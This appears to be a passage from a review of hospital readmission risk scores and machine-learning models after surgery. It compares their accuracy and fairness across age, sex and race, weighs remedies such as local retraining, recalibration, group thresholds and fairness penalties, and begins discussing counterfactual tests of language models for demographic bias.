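Suppose two patients each have a planned operation and go home after six days with low hemoglobin and normal sodium. Neither has had any other hospital care in the past year. One had a hip replacement. The other had rectal cancer removed, has a new stoma and was discharged from a surgical ward.

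| Score | Hip replacement | Rectal cancer surgery |
|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 4 of 13 (low-risk) | 4 of 13 (low-risk) |
| Simplified HOSPITAL | 3 of 12 (low-risk) | 5 of 12 (high-risk) |
| LACE | 4 of 19 (low-risk) | 6 of 19 (low-risk) |

The full HOSPITAL score gives the two patients the same score, although the second appears to have a much higher risk based on the Christchurch figures. The simplified version scores them differently only because it counts any active cancer diagnosis. If the second patient had the same surgery for a noncancerous disease, the simplified scores would also be the same.

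### LACE in South African surgical patients

Van Walraven and colleagues included surgical patients when they built LACE, but the score has no item for the operation. Tokac, Chipps and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing in the LACE Index Scoring Tool*, tested LACE with the common threshold of 10 on the 2012 to 2022 records of general and trauma surgery patients at a hospital in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa.

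| | General surgery | Trauma surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the comparison | 19,120 | 12,590 |
| Mean age | 49 | 34 |
| Women | 53% | 15% |
| Unplanned readmission | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Labelled high-risk | 30% | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 44.8% | 13.8% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 91.6% |
| PPV | 16.9% | 10.1% |

LACE's false negative rate was 55% in general surgery and 86% in trauma surgery. The typical trauma patient was a young man with no chronic disease who came in as an emergency and went home within a few days. Such a patient scores about 5 points, so few trauma patients reach the high-risk threshold of 10, whether or not they will be readmitted. In both groups, patients labelled high-risk were about one and a half times as likely to be readmitted as the average patient, so the label was about equally informative, but LACE gave it to far fewer trauma patients.

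This difference between services can create a difference between the sexes. Suppose LACE missed the same share of readmitted women and men within each service. In trauma surgery, 724 of the 804 readmitted patients were men, while general surgery had slightly more readmitted women than men. Across both services, LACE would then miss about 68% of the readmitted men and 57% of the readmitted women. An auditor who looked only at the combined figures might attribute the 11-percentage-point gap to how the score works for men. The same mechanism would produce a gap by age, since trauma patients were 15 years younger on average.

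Some of the LACE items did not work as intended in these patients. LACE adds points for long stays, but readmitted trauma patients had slightly shorter stays than those who were not readmitted. It adds 3 points for an emergency admission, but in general surgery only 38% of the readmitted patients had come in as emergencies, compared with 51% of the rest. Readmitted general surgery patients still scored 1.35 points higher on average. Judging by the published averages for the other items, earlier emergency department visits account for nearly all of that difference.

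The study has several weaknesses as a test of LACE:

- Tokac and colleagues changed the score. They gave either 0 or 4 points for emergency visits, instead of 1 per visit, and included age in the comorbidity index.
- The hospital had no coded list of chronic diseases, so software searched the free-text notes for keywords. It agreed with two clinicians 87% of the time, but they checked only 52 patients.
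- The paper also says that 10.63% of general surgery patients scored 10 or more. The sensitivity and specificity imply 30%, which fits the average score and the PPV much better.
- It is unclear how the researchers treated planned returns. The introduction says that they classified patients readmitted within 30 days as unplanned readmissions, but the tables put planned readmissions in the comparison group. If some scheduled returns did count as unplanned, that could help to explain why so many of the readmitted general surgery patients had originally come in for planned care.

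### A surgical calculator in bowel surgery

Surgeons have their own risk models. The best known in the United States is the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which draws on the college's national quality registry, NSQIP. The calculator uses 20 facts about the patient, plus the planned operation, to predict several outcomes, including readmission.

In *Preparing for participation in the centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' bundle*, Collins, Abel and colleagues (2022) applied the calculator to 252 Medicare patients who had major bowel surgery at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2014 and 2016. It predicted readmission within 30 days poorly, with an AUC of 0.58. At most 43 of these patients were readmitted in that time, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.48 to 0.68. The calculator may have been no better than chance for this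 group, or about as good as LACE usually is.

Collins and colleagues point out that their patients were older and sicker than the registry's colorectal patients, and more often had emergency surgery or cancer that had spread. Another likely reason for the calculator's lower accuracy is that all of their patients had the same broad kind of operation, so it couldn't gain accuracy by ranking bowel surgery as riskier than minor outpatient procedures. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, the study of American veterans, a model with much the same variables had an AUC of 0.76 across many kinds of surgery, and 60% of those cases were outpatient operations. The two studies differ in other ways, but the mix of operations probably explains some of the gap in accuracy.

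The calculator also makes its prediction before the operation, so it can't account for complications during the stay. In the Pittsburgh spine study, 66% of the readmitted patients had a complication before they left hospital, compared with 28% of the others.

An early prediction lets the hospital plan ahead, but a patient wrongly labelled high-risk before an operation might not get it, whereas the same error afterwards leads only to an unnecessary phone call. The San Francisco hospital was preparing for a program in which Medicare pays a fixed amount, set at $60,000, for the surgery and the following 90 days of care. Readmitted patients were 2.5 times as likely to cost more than that. Collins and colleagues warn that a hospital in this position could use a risk score to limit access to surgery.

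### A score made for spine surgery

A score designed for one kind of surgery can include the details that general scores leave out. Lin and colleagues built theirs from 653 patients of three surgeons at one center, of whom 44 (6.7%) had an unplanned readmission. It runs from 0 to 30 points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Complication in hospital that required another operation | 7 |
| Any complication in hospital | 5 |
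| Length of stay: 0–2 / 3–5 / 6–10 / 11 or more days | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Chronic disease and age combined | 0 to 4 |
| Surgery for an injury | 3 |
| Surgery for wear and tear of the spine | −1 |
| Admissions in the past year: 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 or more | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Operation on the upper or middle back | 2 |

Earlier admissions account for at most a tenth of the points, compared with 5 of 13 in the HOSPITAL score, even though the paper's title highlights them. Complications and length of stay account for up to 18 points.

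Lin and colleagues compared the spine score with their hospital system's standard score, an XGBoost model trained on 1.1 million discharges from 17 hospitals. The C-index, which measures ranking much as the AUC does, was 0.79 for the spine score and 0.71 for the standard score. The published readmission rates imply that 38 patients scored 15 points or more on the spine score and that 15 of them returned. The standard score's top two risk categories held 65 patients, of whom 11 returned. A nurse using the spine score would have had fewer patients to call and reached more of those who returned.

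The comparison gives the spine score a strong advantage, however, because Lin and colleagues tested it on the same patients they had used to build it, while the standard model had never been fitted to this group. The group had only 44 readmissions, so some of the spine score's points probably reflect chance. The confidence intervals, 0.71 to 0.86 and 0.64 to 0.78, also overlap. A fairer test would apply both scores to new spine patients and include a version of the standard model that also accounts for complications.

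Even if such a score holds up, a hospital can't easily build one for every operation. At a readmission rate of 6.7%, it would need about 3,000 operations to observe 200 readmissions, and it may never perform a rare operation that many times.

### What predicts readmission in medical and surgical patients

An alternative is to fit separate models to a few large groups of patients, as Medicare does with its five cohorts. Havranek, Hwang and colleagues compared two such groups at eight private Swiss hospitals in *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* (2025). They trained random forests on 45,073 medical stays and 155,726 surgical or gynecological ones, using only information available by 9 a.m. on the day of discharge.

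Medical patients were older than surgical patients (mean age 69 compared with 59) and had a higher rate of unplanned readmission (6.5% compared with 3.1%). But the surgical group was so much larger that it accounted for 62% of all unplanned readmissions. A single hospital-wide threshold that mostly labelled medical patients high-risk could therefore miss most of the patients who would return.

The AUC was 0.72 for the medical model and 0.78 for the surgical one. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the models missed similar shares of the patients who were readmitted, 30% and 27%. The published rates imply that about 11% of the medical patients flagged as high risk were readmitted, compared with 7% of the surgical patients flagged, mainly because a smaller share of surgical patients were readmitted overall.

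The table shows how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions.

| Information | Medical | Surgical |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and chronic diseases | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| Nurses' assessments | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Earlier use of health care | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Drugs | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Hospital and physician, including caseload | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Course of the stay, such as operating time and anesthesia | 7.7% | 12.1% |
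| Which procedures the patient had | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Age, sex, insurance and nationality | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Procedures and the course of the stay together made up about 21% of the surgical model and 14% of the medical one. Earlier emergency visits mattered more for medical patients (4.1% compared with 2.7%), and the number of patients a physician had treated mattered more for surgical ones (3.2% compared with 2.5%). HOSPITAL relies heavily on past admissions, so it suits medical patients better.

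The differences are moderate, though, and diagnoses came first in both groups. The percentages also measure how much each variable helped the trees separate patients, not whether it raised or lowered risk. They tend to favor variables with many possible values, and a category with hundreds of codes has more chances to contribute than one with four items.

The study by Havranek and colleagues doesn't show how much separate models for medical and surgical patients help. They also trained one model on all patients, which had an AUC of 0.78, but did not report how well it ranked patients within each group. Part of its AUC must come from ranking medical patients above surgical ones. The data covered only readmissions within the hospitals' own network, and nearly 80% of admissions were planned, so the results may not apply to a public hospital with many emergencies.

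### Scheduled returns

Surgery also makes the readmission label harder to define, because some treatments take more than one stay. A surgeon may replace one knee and then, three weeks later, the other, or split a long spine operation between two stays. An all-cause label counts the second stay as a readmission even though it was planned.

CMS uses billing codes to separate planned from unplanned returns. Its rules always treat a few kinds of care as planned, such as organ transplants and maintenance chemotherapy. Any other return counts as planned only if the patient has a procedure that hospitals normally schedule and the main diagnosis is neither an acute illness nor a complication of earlier care. Returning to have an arthritic second knee replaced is therefore planned, while returning for surgery on an infected new knee is unplanned. Havranek and colleagues used a version of these rules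 adapted to Swiss codes. Lin and colleagues excluded planned stays such as those for steroid injections or hardware removal.

A score's apparent accuracy can change considerably depending on which readmissions the label counts. Suppose that after 1,000 knee replacements, 33 patients have an unplanned readmission and 20 return for a scheduled replacement of the other knee. A score flags all 20 scheduled patients as high-risk, because their notes mention the next operation, but only 13 of the 33 unplanned ones. With an all-cause label, the score misses 20 of 53 readmissions, a false-negative rate of 38%. With a label that counts only unplanned readmissions, it misses 20 of 33, or 61%. If one group of patients has more staged operations than another, the all-cause label will also make the score look better for that group.

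Jiang and colleagues did not explain why NYUTron's accuracy varied between clinical departments. Scheduled returns may be one reason. The model was trained on an all-cause label and gave much higher predicted risks to planned returns, which are probably common in a cancer department and rare in general medicine. Differences in base rate may be another reason, because NYUTron uses the same 7% threshold in every department. A well-calibrated model would put most patients below that threshold in a department where only 3% return, but might put nearly all of them above it where 20% return.

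The hospital system includes an orthopedic hospital, so a single threshold applies to very different patients. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested versions of the model at two of the system's hospitals, in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and each version did best at the hospital whose readmission data it was trained on. Departments within a hospital may differ at least as much, which would be a reason to check the model's accuracy in each department before using it. The later work has a narrower scope, and the researchers hope to train models on patients beyond internal medicine, according to Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper.

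### A fairness audit of knee replacement

Studying a single operation removes most differences between procedures, so any remaining gaps between groups need another explanation. The largest single-operation audit of readmission models is *"Fairness" Analysis of Machine Learning Models Predicting Readmission* by Shimizu, Raza and colleagues (2026). They used NSQIP records of 267,428 patients who had a total knee replacement, of whom 8,710 (3.3%) were readmitted within 30 days. They trained four models and compared groups by age, gender, race, ethnicity and diabetes. For each fairness measure, they accepted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, the range used in the four-fifths rule.

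For readmission, three groups fell outside the range on the predictive equality ratio, which divides one group's FPR by another's.

| Comparison | Ratio of FPRs |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.47 |
| Hispanic compared with non-Hispanic patients | 0.53 |
| Non-White compared with White patients | 0.75 |

Among patients who were not readmitted, women were thus about half as likely as men to be falsely labeled high-risk. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to identify high-risk patients in these groups, reasoning that a lower FPR means a higher FNR. That is true when a hospital moves the threshold for a single group, but not necessarily when comparing two groups.

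Base rates can't explain the gaps by race and ethnicity, because they were almost the same (3.4% for Hispanic patients and 3.2% for non-Hispanic patients, for example). By Chouldechova's formula, a lower FPR must then come with a higher FNR, a higher PPV or both. Suppose the FNR is 20% in both groups, and the FPR is 1.06% for Hispanic patients and 2% for non-Hispanic patients, which gives the published ratio of 0.53. The PPV would then be about 73% for Hispanic patients and 57% for non-Hispanic patients, so the model's high-risk label would be more reliable for Hispanic patients. The FPR ratios alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the model misses a larger share of readmissions among Hispanic patients.

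Ratios can also exaggerate small differences. In the example, the two false positive rates are less than 1 percentage point apart, but the model fails the test by a wide margin.

A larger concern is the models' accuracy. The best one, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.98 for readmission. McGillion and colleagues got 0.67 with a detailed set of risk factors, and the best models in the other studies here stay below 0.85. An AUC of 0.98 suggests that the model used information that would not be available at discharge, or that copies of the same patients were in both the training and test data. NSQIP records complications for 30 days after surgery, including those that begin at home, so a model that used them would in effect include the reasons some patients had returned. If something like this happened, the fairness results may not apply to a model that a hospital could use.

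Shimizu and colleagues also predicted stays of three days or more, which 10.7% of patients had. For this outcome, the disadvantaged groups differed significantly from the others on every measure except overall accuracy. Some of these gaps were unavoidable because the groups had different rates of long stays, such as 16.1% for non-White patients and 9.8% for White patients.

The researchers then used open-source software to try three ways of reducing the gaps. One changed the thresholds for different groups after training, and the other two reweighted the data and retrained the model. For each attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, they kept the method that worked best and measured fairness again. Several of the methods reduced the gaps, both for readmission and for long stays, but some fairness measures improved while others got worse.

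### Audits of other operations

Few audits of other operations look at readmission, and their results are mixed. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reports that four readmission models for colorectal cancer surgery passed the four-fifths rule for Black patients but failed it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Fewer than 6% of the patients were in that category, and some may have been misclassified. A neural network had smaller disparities than the other three models, which included logistic regression, so a simpler model is not necessarily fairer.

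The veterans' study found no clear racial gap in its readmission model. Sensitivity was 2 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, with a confidence interval from 2 points lower to 6 points higher, and AUC was about the same for both groups. This is stronger evidence than most because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap as large as the 14 points the study found between women and men.

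*Risk stratification with explainable machine learning for 30-day procedure-related mortality* covers procedures for blocked arteries, mostly in the legs. It reports no significant difference in AUC for readmission by race, sex or age. It describes the model as performing equally well in all groups, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equal performance. The P values for sex are the same as those for age (.130 for readmission and .804 for death), which suggests that someone copied one pair by mistake.

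*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Predictive Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Pean, Buddhiraju and colleagues, 2025) aimed to test joint replacement models in racial and ethnic minority patients, but for complications instead of readmission. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* (Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues, 2024) predicted readmission after 38,581 hip, knee and shoulder replacements, and adjusted its model for bias by gender and insurance type.

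In spine surgery, the evidence on fairness is also about complications. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes FAIR-MTL, a model that predicts complications after spinal fusion. The share of patients it labelled high-risk differed by less than 6 percentage points between women and men and between age groups, but its developers did not test it by race. The review's table of studies on bias has no entry for heart surgery, although coronary bypass is one of the two kinds of surgery for which Medicare penalizes hospitals with excess readmissions.

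## Ways to reduce the differences, and what they cost

A hospital that finds a gap between groups can try to narrow it in several ways, such as changing the outcome the model predicts or the threshold that triggers a nurse's call. Each remedy addresses a particular kind of bias and can leave others unchanged or make them worse. A hospital can change the predicted outcome or retrain the model on local data without treating groups differently, but most other remedies depend on knowing which group a patient belongs to.

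### A better label

Changing a model's label helps when the recorded outcome reflects need less well in one group than in another. The clearest success involves the cost-prediction tools described earlier, which underestimated Black patients' needs. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues audited one of these tools using data from 49,618 primary care patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy therefore need not conflict when the original label measures the wrong thing, although the audit covered only one algorithm at one academic center.

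Readmission has no equally simple replacement. The easiest improvement is to stop counting planned returns, as NYUTron's label did. *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* describes a check of an algorithm that separates planned from unplanned returns. Reviewers read the charts of 300 of 4,019 readmissions and agreed with 94.1% of the algorithm's "unplanned" flags. The published totals imply that they disagreed with about 12 of its 29 "planned" flags, so a model trained on this label would miss some real unplanned returns. Checking also takes time, and the researchers didn't have the staff to review more charts.

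Removing planned readmissions does not help identify patients who need a hospital but stay at home. Finding them requires asking patients directly. Van Walraven and colleagues phoned patients to learn about readmissions when they built LACE, and similar calls could be used to ask whether patients had been too ill to manage at home. None of the readmission models described so far was trained on such answers.

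### Local retraining

Retraining a model on local patients addresses gaps that arise because the original training patients differ from those a hospital treats. It can improve both ranking and calibration. For example, retraining the Medicare model narrowed the racial gaps in Maryland and Florida, although the thresholds changed at the same time.

Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on ClinicLLM, the model that reads admission notes. They fine-tuned it on 161,773 notes pooled from four hospitals, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each hospital's own notes. The table shows the results on new patients from after the training period.

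| Hospital | Its own training notes | AUC, shared model | AUC, local model | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Second | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Third | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Smallest | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

With local training, the AUC at the smallest hospital rose from 51.2%, barely better than guessing, to 57.2%, still below LACE's usual AUC. At the largest hospital, it fell slightly. Calibration is a better reason to train locally, since the average gap between predicted and observed risk at the third hospital fell from 27 percentage points to 8.

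Rahman and colleagues also tried to improve predictions at the two smaller hospitals by adding similar notes from the other hospitals. This raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both when tested on notes from the training period, but lowered it at both on later patients, to 0.679 and 0.500, so a hospital that tested only on the older notes would have chosen the wrong method.

These results are by hospital, not by patient group, so they don't show whether local training helped patients above 60, the age group in which ClinicLLM ranked patients least accurately.

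### Recalibration within groups

If a model overstates risk in one group and understates it in another, a hospital can correct the predictions for each group separately. It usually does this by fitting the calibration regression described earlier to each group and adjusting that group's predictions with the resulting intercept and slope. This reduces differences in calibration but normally leaves the AUC within each group unchanged.

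Recalibration can widen a gap in false negative rates. ClinicLLM's predictions for patients under 18, for example, were mostly too high. Correcting them would make these patients' probabilities more accurate but also lower, so the hospital would miss more of their readmissions unless it also changed its threshold for flagging patients.

Roy and colleagues compared recalibrating scores for each group with setting a separate threshold for each group, in 48 runs on synthetic data. They measured the error gap between groups as the larger of the gaps in false negative rate and false positive rate. Recalibration gave more accurate probabilities but narrowed the error gap in only 19 runs. Separate thresholds narrowed it in all 48, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. The size of this reduction depends on how the researchers generated the data, so it would probably differ in a real hospital.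 The difference between the two methods is expected, because well-calibrated scores can still have unequal error rates.

### A separate threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group directly targets gaps in error rates. One example is Fry and colleagues' age-adjusted thresholds for LACE. Another option is to choose thresholds that equalize the false negative rate, which Roy and colleagues consider the most important measure for readmission.

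Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 patients aged 18 to 35 and 2,000 over 60, and a nurse calls everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. As with ClinicLLM, the readmission rate and AUC are 8.5% and 0.81 for the younger group, and 20% and 0.65 for the older group. The example assumes that scores follow bell curves and that predictions are well calibrated, which ClinicLLM's were not.

| | Age 18–35, threshold 20% | Age 18–35, threshold 12.5% | Above 60, threshold 20% |
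|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 170 | 170 | 400 |
| Readmitted and labelled high-risk | 73 | 103 | 243 |
| Readmitted and labelled low-risk | 97 | 67 | 157 |
| False alarms | 143 | 304 | 628 |
| FNR | 57% | 39% | 39% |
| FPR | 8% | 17% | 39% |
| PPV | 34% | 25% | 28% |

Lowering the younger group's threshold to 12.5% equalizes the FNRs. The nurse reaches 30 more of the younger patients who will return and makes 161 more unnecessary calls, or about five for each patient found. Whether that is too many depends on why the hospital chose 20%. At a risk of exactly 20%, one patient in five returns, so the threshold makes sense if reaching that patient is worth four unnecessary calls. By that standard, the lower threshold adds slightly too many unnecessary calls for each patient it finds.

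The hospital could instead raise the older group's threshold to about 24%. Both FNRs would then be 57%, and there would be 252 fewer false alarms. But the score would miss 71 more of the older patients who return, without helping anyone in the younger group.

If the nurse has no time for extra calls, the hospital has to lower the threshold for younger patients and raise it for older ones. It can bring both FNRs to 45% while keeping the list at its original 1,087 patients. It then finds 20 more of the younger patients who return and 24 fewer of the older ones. The total found falls only from 316 to 312 in this example, but all the newly missed patients are older.

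When capacity is limited, a hospital can set thresholds for the greatest total net benefit, or it can favor the group that benefits least and accept a lower total. Net benefit is the number of patients a score correctly identifies minus its false alarms, weighted by how much harm they do. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) discusses this kind of choice. It suggests plotting the options that no other option beats on both total benefit and benefit to the group that benefits least, so that decision-makers can see how much of one they would give up for the other.

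#### Joint replacement patients in the southeastern United States

In the example, the false positive rates still differ after the false negative rates match. Equalizing both is harder because the score is much better at distinguishing who will be readmitted among younger patients than among older ones. The hospital would have to deliberately make the younger group's labels less accurate.

Digumarthi and colleagues built a joint replacement model at the hospital system Novant Health and tried to equalize both rates by gender, Medicare status and Medicaid status. The model is a random forest that predicts risk before the operation, with an AUC of 0.738. When the researchers matched patients with otherwise similar records, being a woman added 1.5 percentage points to the risk, Medicare added 3.3 and Medicaid 3.1.

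Digumarthi and colleagues then used Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, to choose the thresholds. Its standard method finds two thresholds for each group and picks between them at random for each patient, so that the groups' error rates match on average. They didn't want a patient's result to change from one run to the next, so they replaced the two thresholds with their weighted average. They then divided each patient's predicted risk by the group's threshold to get a ratio, x, and reported x / (x + 1) as the adjusted score. A patient at their group's threshold scores 0.5. If the thresholds for two groups were 16% and 25%, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would score 0.56 in the first group and 0.44 in the second.

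The adjusted score is no longer a probability that a doctor could quote. Averaging the thresholds may also undo some of the equality, since error rates don't change in proportion to the threshold. Digumarthi and colleagues report that the adjusted scores met their fairness condition. They graph the error rates before and after adjustment but don't give the numbers in the text, so it is hard to tell how much the gaps narrowed or how much accuracy was lost. The AUC of 0.738 probably describes the model before adjustment, because it comes from a comparison with three other unadjusted models.

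The outcome is also a problem, because equal error rates for it would not establish equal error rates for readmission. It combines unplanned readmission, an emergency department visit within 30 days, and discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, which together affected 16.6% of cases. Readmissions were probably a small part of that total, since only 3.3% of patients were readmitted in the national knee replacement data that Shimizu and colleagues used. The care team decides who goes to a nursing facility, and may send patients there because they have nobody at home. Relationship status was the second most important variable in the model.

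### Training with a fairness penalty

Instead of adjusting a finished model, developers can change what training rewards. Ordinary training makes the prediction error as small as possible. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

total loss = prediction error + λ × difference between groups

When the penalty's weight, λ, is zero, the model is trained as usual. As λ grows, training sacrifices more accuracy to make predictions similar across groups. Developers can measure the difference between groups among all patients (demographic parity), only among readmitted patients (equal opportunity), or separately among patients who are readmitted and those who aren't (equalized odds). The penalty therefore targets differences in how often the score flags patients in each group or in its error rates, but not in calibration.

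In 2020, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested such penalties in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on data from 198,644 Stanford patients, 8.1 million people in an American insurance claims database and 26,170 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. They predicted 30-day readmission in the first two datasets, using only what was known at admission, and raised λ in ten steps from 0.001 to 10.

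At Stanford, the effect on readmission models depended on which groups the researchers compared:

- **Age:** With the strongest equal-opportunity penalty, the difference in predictions between age groups almost disappeared, falling from 0.041 to 0.001 on the study's scale. The AUC dropped sharply in every age group.
- **Sex:** The same kind of penalty failed at its own aim. At the highest λ, predictions for women and men who returned differed more than before (0.0069 compared with 0.0056).
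- **Race:** Without a penalty, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, although the average predicted risk in each group was within 1 percentage point of the observed rate. A demographic parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69.

Across the databases and outcomes, stronger equal-opportunity and equalized-odds penalties nearly always made models less accurate for every group, including those they were meant to help. The gain for Black patients was an exception. Calibration within groups also generally got worse. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects and sometimes changed little.

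Some of the damage to calibration is unavoidable. Of the Stanford patients, 4.0% of those aged 30 to 44 were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 5.6% of those aged 55 to 64. A model that gives both groups the same average risk must be wrong about at least one of them. The researchers note that their penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that training under a strict fairness constraint might do less damage.

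#### Helping the worst-served group

A year later, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried to improve the model for whichever group it served worst, instead of making predictions equal across groups. This approach addresses differences in AUC and calibration, and in principle it doesn't have to make the model worse for any group. Using records of 212,140 Stanford patients, they tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the training data so that every group counted equally, and using a training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. They tested each method with patients grouped by age, by sex and by race. For 30-day readmission, none of the methods did better than ordinary training on all patients' data.

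Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better results for a group may require more data on its patients or a less noisy prediction problem. That fits the evidence on older patients, who are well represented in the data but still hard to rank by risk. According to the 2024 review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Pfohl's group advised against fairness terms in training in a 2022 study and recommended adjusting thresholds afterwards.

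A fairness penalty can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) reports that a penalty cut average unfairness by 85% while accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point and sensitivity rose by 1 point. Accuracy is not very informative here, because the unpenalized model was 95% accurate but found only 37% of the patients who developed kidney failure. Predicting kidney failure is also a different task from predicting readmission, so the result mainly shows that a penalty's effect on performance varies with the problem.

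#### Reweighting in 2026

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, changed the training data instead of adding a penalty. They gave more weight to patients from underrepresented racial groups, without using race as an input to the model, and added variables that record which entries are missing. These changes address bias from unrepresentative or incomplete data.

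They compared the result with an ordinary random forest on 20,203 hospital stays of diabetes patients, 11.2% of which led to a readmission within 30 days. They repeated the comparison on synthetic Medicare claims.

| | Diabetes, ordinary | Diabetes, adjusted | Synthetic claims, ordinary | Synthetic claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
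| Largest gap between racial groups in the share labelled high-risk | 21 points | 12 points | 69 points | 73 points |
| Lowest group's sensitivity divided by the highest group's | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

For the diabetes patients, the shares labelled high-risk became more similar across groups, but the model ranked patients slightly less accurately and sensitivity became less equal. On the synthetic claims, both fairness measures got slightly worse. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe this as a trade-off between fairness, calibration and discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk).

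Some of the trade-off may come from how the measures work. If a model labels fewer people high-risk, so that the share falls from 40% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 8% in another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 but the ratio worsens from 0.5 to 0.4. The sensitivity ratios are also imprecise because some racial groups were small. For the diabetes patients, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.22 to 0.69 and 0.10 to 0.55.

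Reweighting improved the Brier score, but both models' probabilities were poor. Giving every diabetes patient the average risk of 11.2% would produce a score of about 0.10, less than half that of either model. Recalibration would probably have helped far more than reweighting did.

### Should age or sex count?

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe a growing debate among health researchers over whether a clinical score should use a patient's demographic group at all. The debate mostly concerns race, but many of the arguments also apply to age and sex.

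The argument for using group as an input is that it makes predictions more accurate. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives the example of diabetes screening. A model without race and ethnicity underestimates the risk of some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, which leads to advice against a test that would probably help them. It also leads to some White patients being sent for a test that will probably do them more harm than good. A readmission score without age could produce similar errors if a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same diagnoses and hospital history have different risks.

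Adding a group variable doesn't help every group, though. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) reports that a race-specific clinical model performed worse for Black men and for men in the "other" race category. It recommends including race in a model only where there is evidence of a gain, but still recording it to check the model's performance. The evidence that including sex improves readmission models is weak. Separate models for women and men made almost no difference in Markus's Dutch study. In the Swiss models, age, sex, insurance and nationality together supplied less than 3% of the information.

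Including a group variable can also lead a model to reproduce bias in the label. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the variable would make it easier for the model to give group B scores that are too low. Leaving it out only partly prevents this, because other variables may reveal the group.

Older patients could fairly object to separate age thresholds for a different reason. A younger patient could get a call when an older one with the same predicted risk would not. If age is only an input to the model, it changes the risk estimate, but the hospital can still treat everyone with the same estimate alike. In the example with 2,000 patients in each age group, the lower threshold adds 191 younger patients with predicted risks between 12.5% and 20%. The hospital would leave 728 older patients in the same range off the list, and 118 of them would be readmitted.

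Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that two patients who will both be readmitted are also alike, and that a single threshold makes the younger one more likely to go home without help. Legal limits aside, the choice depends on whether "like patients" means those with the same predicted risk or the same outcome. When the hospital decides, it knows the predicted risk but not the outcome, which favors a single threshold if a call helps patients of all ages equally.

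That condition may not hold. If a call prevented more readmissions in one age group than in another at the same risk, a lower threshold for that group would send help where it works best. None of the threshold studies measured this. A hospital could do so by choosing at random which patients near the threshold get a call, then comparing readmissions between those who were called and those who weren't in each age group.

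## Do language models change their judgement with a patient's age or sex?

Age and sex are harder to keep out of a language model's input than out of a points table, because a clinical note usually begins with both. Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on them by changing them in the note and running the model again. Most of these tests have looked at decisions other than readmission. In them, changing a patient's age shifts the answers more than changing their sex, and the effect of sex can go in opposite directions in different models.

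### Changing one fact at a time

A counterfactual test keeps the case fixed, changes one stated attribute and compares the answers. For example, a researcher could take the discharge note of a 70-year-old man with heart failure, change "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she", and ask the model for the 30-day readmission risk with each version. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if the answers differ, the edit caused the difference. The test can't show why the model responded to the edit.

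This reasoning only works if the model gives the same answer each time it gets the same question, and many models don't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical model changed its recommended action in 8.7% of exact repeats. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. Researchers call the rate of change on exact repeats the noise floor. If changing a patient's sex alters 9% of answers and repeating the question also alters 9%, the number of changes is no evidence of bias. The direction of the changes can still be informative, because random changes should favor women and men equally often.

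Counting changed labels can also mislead. With a threshold of 20%, an edit that raises the predicted risk from 19% to 21% changes the label, while one that raises it from 5% to 15% does not. It is better to compare the predicted risks as well.

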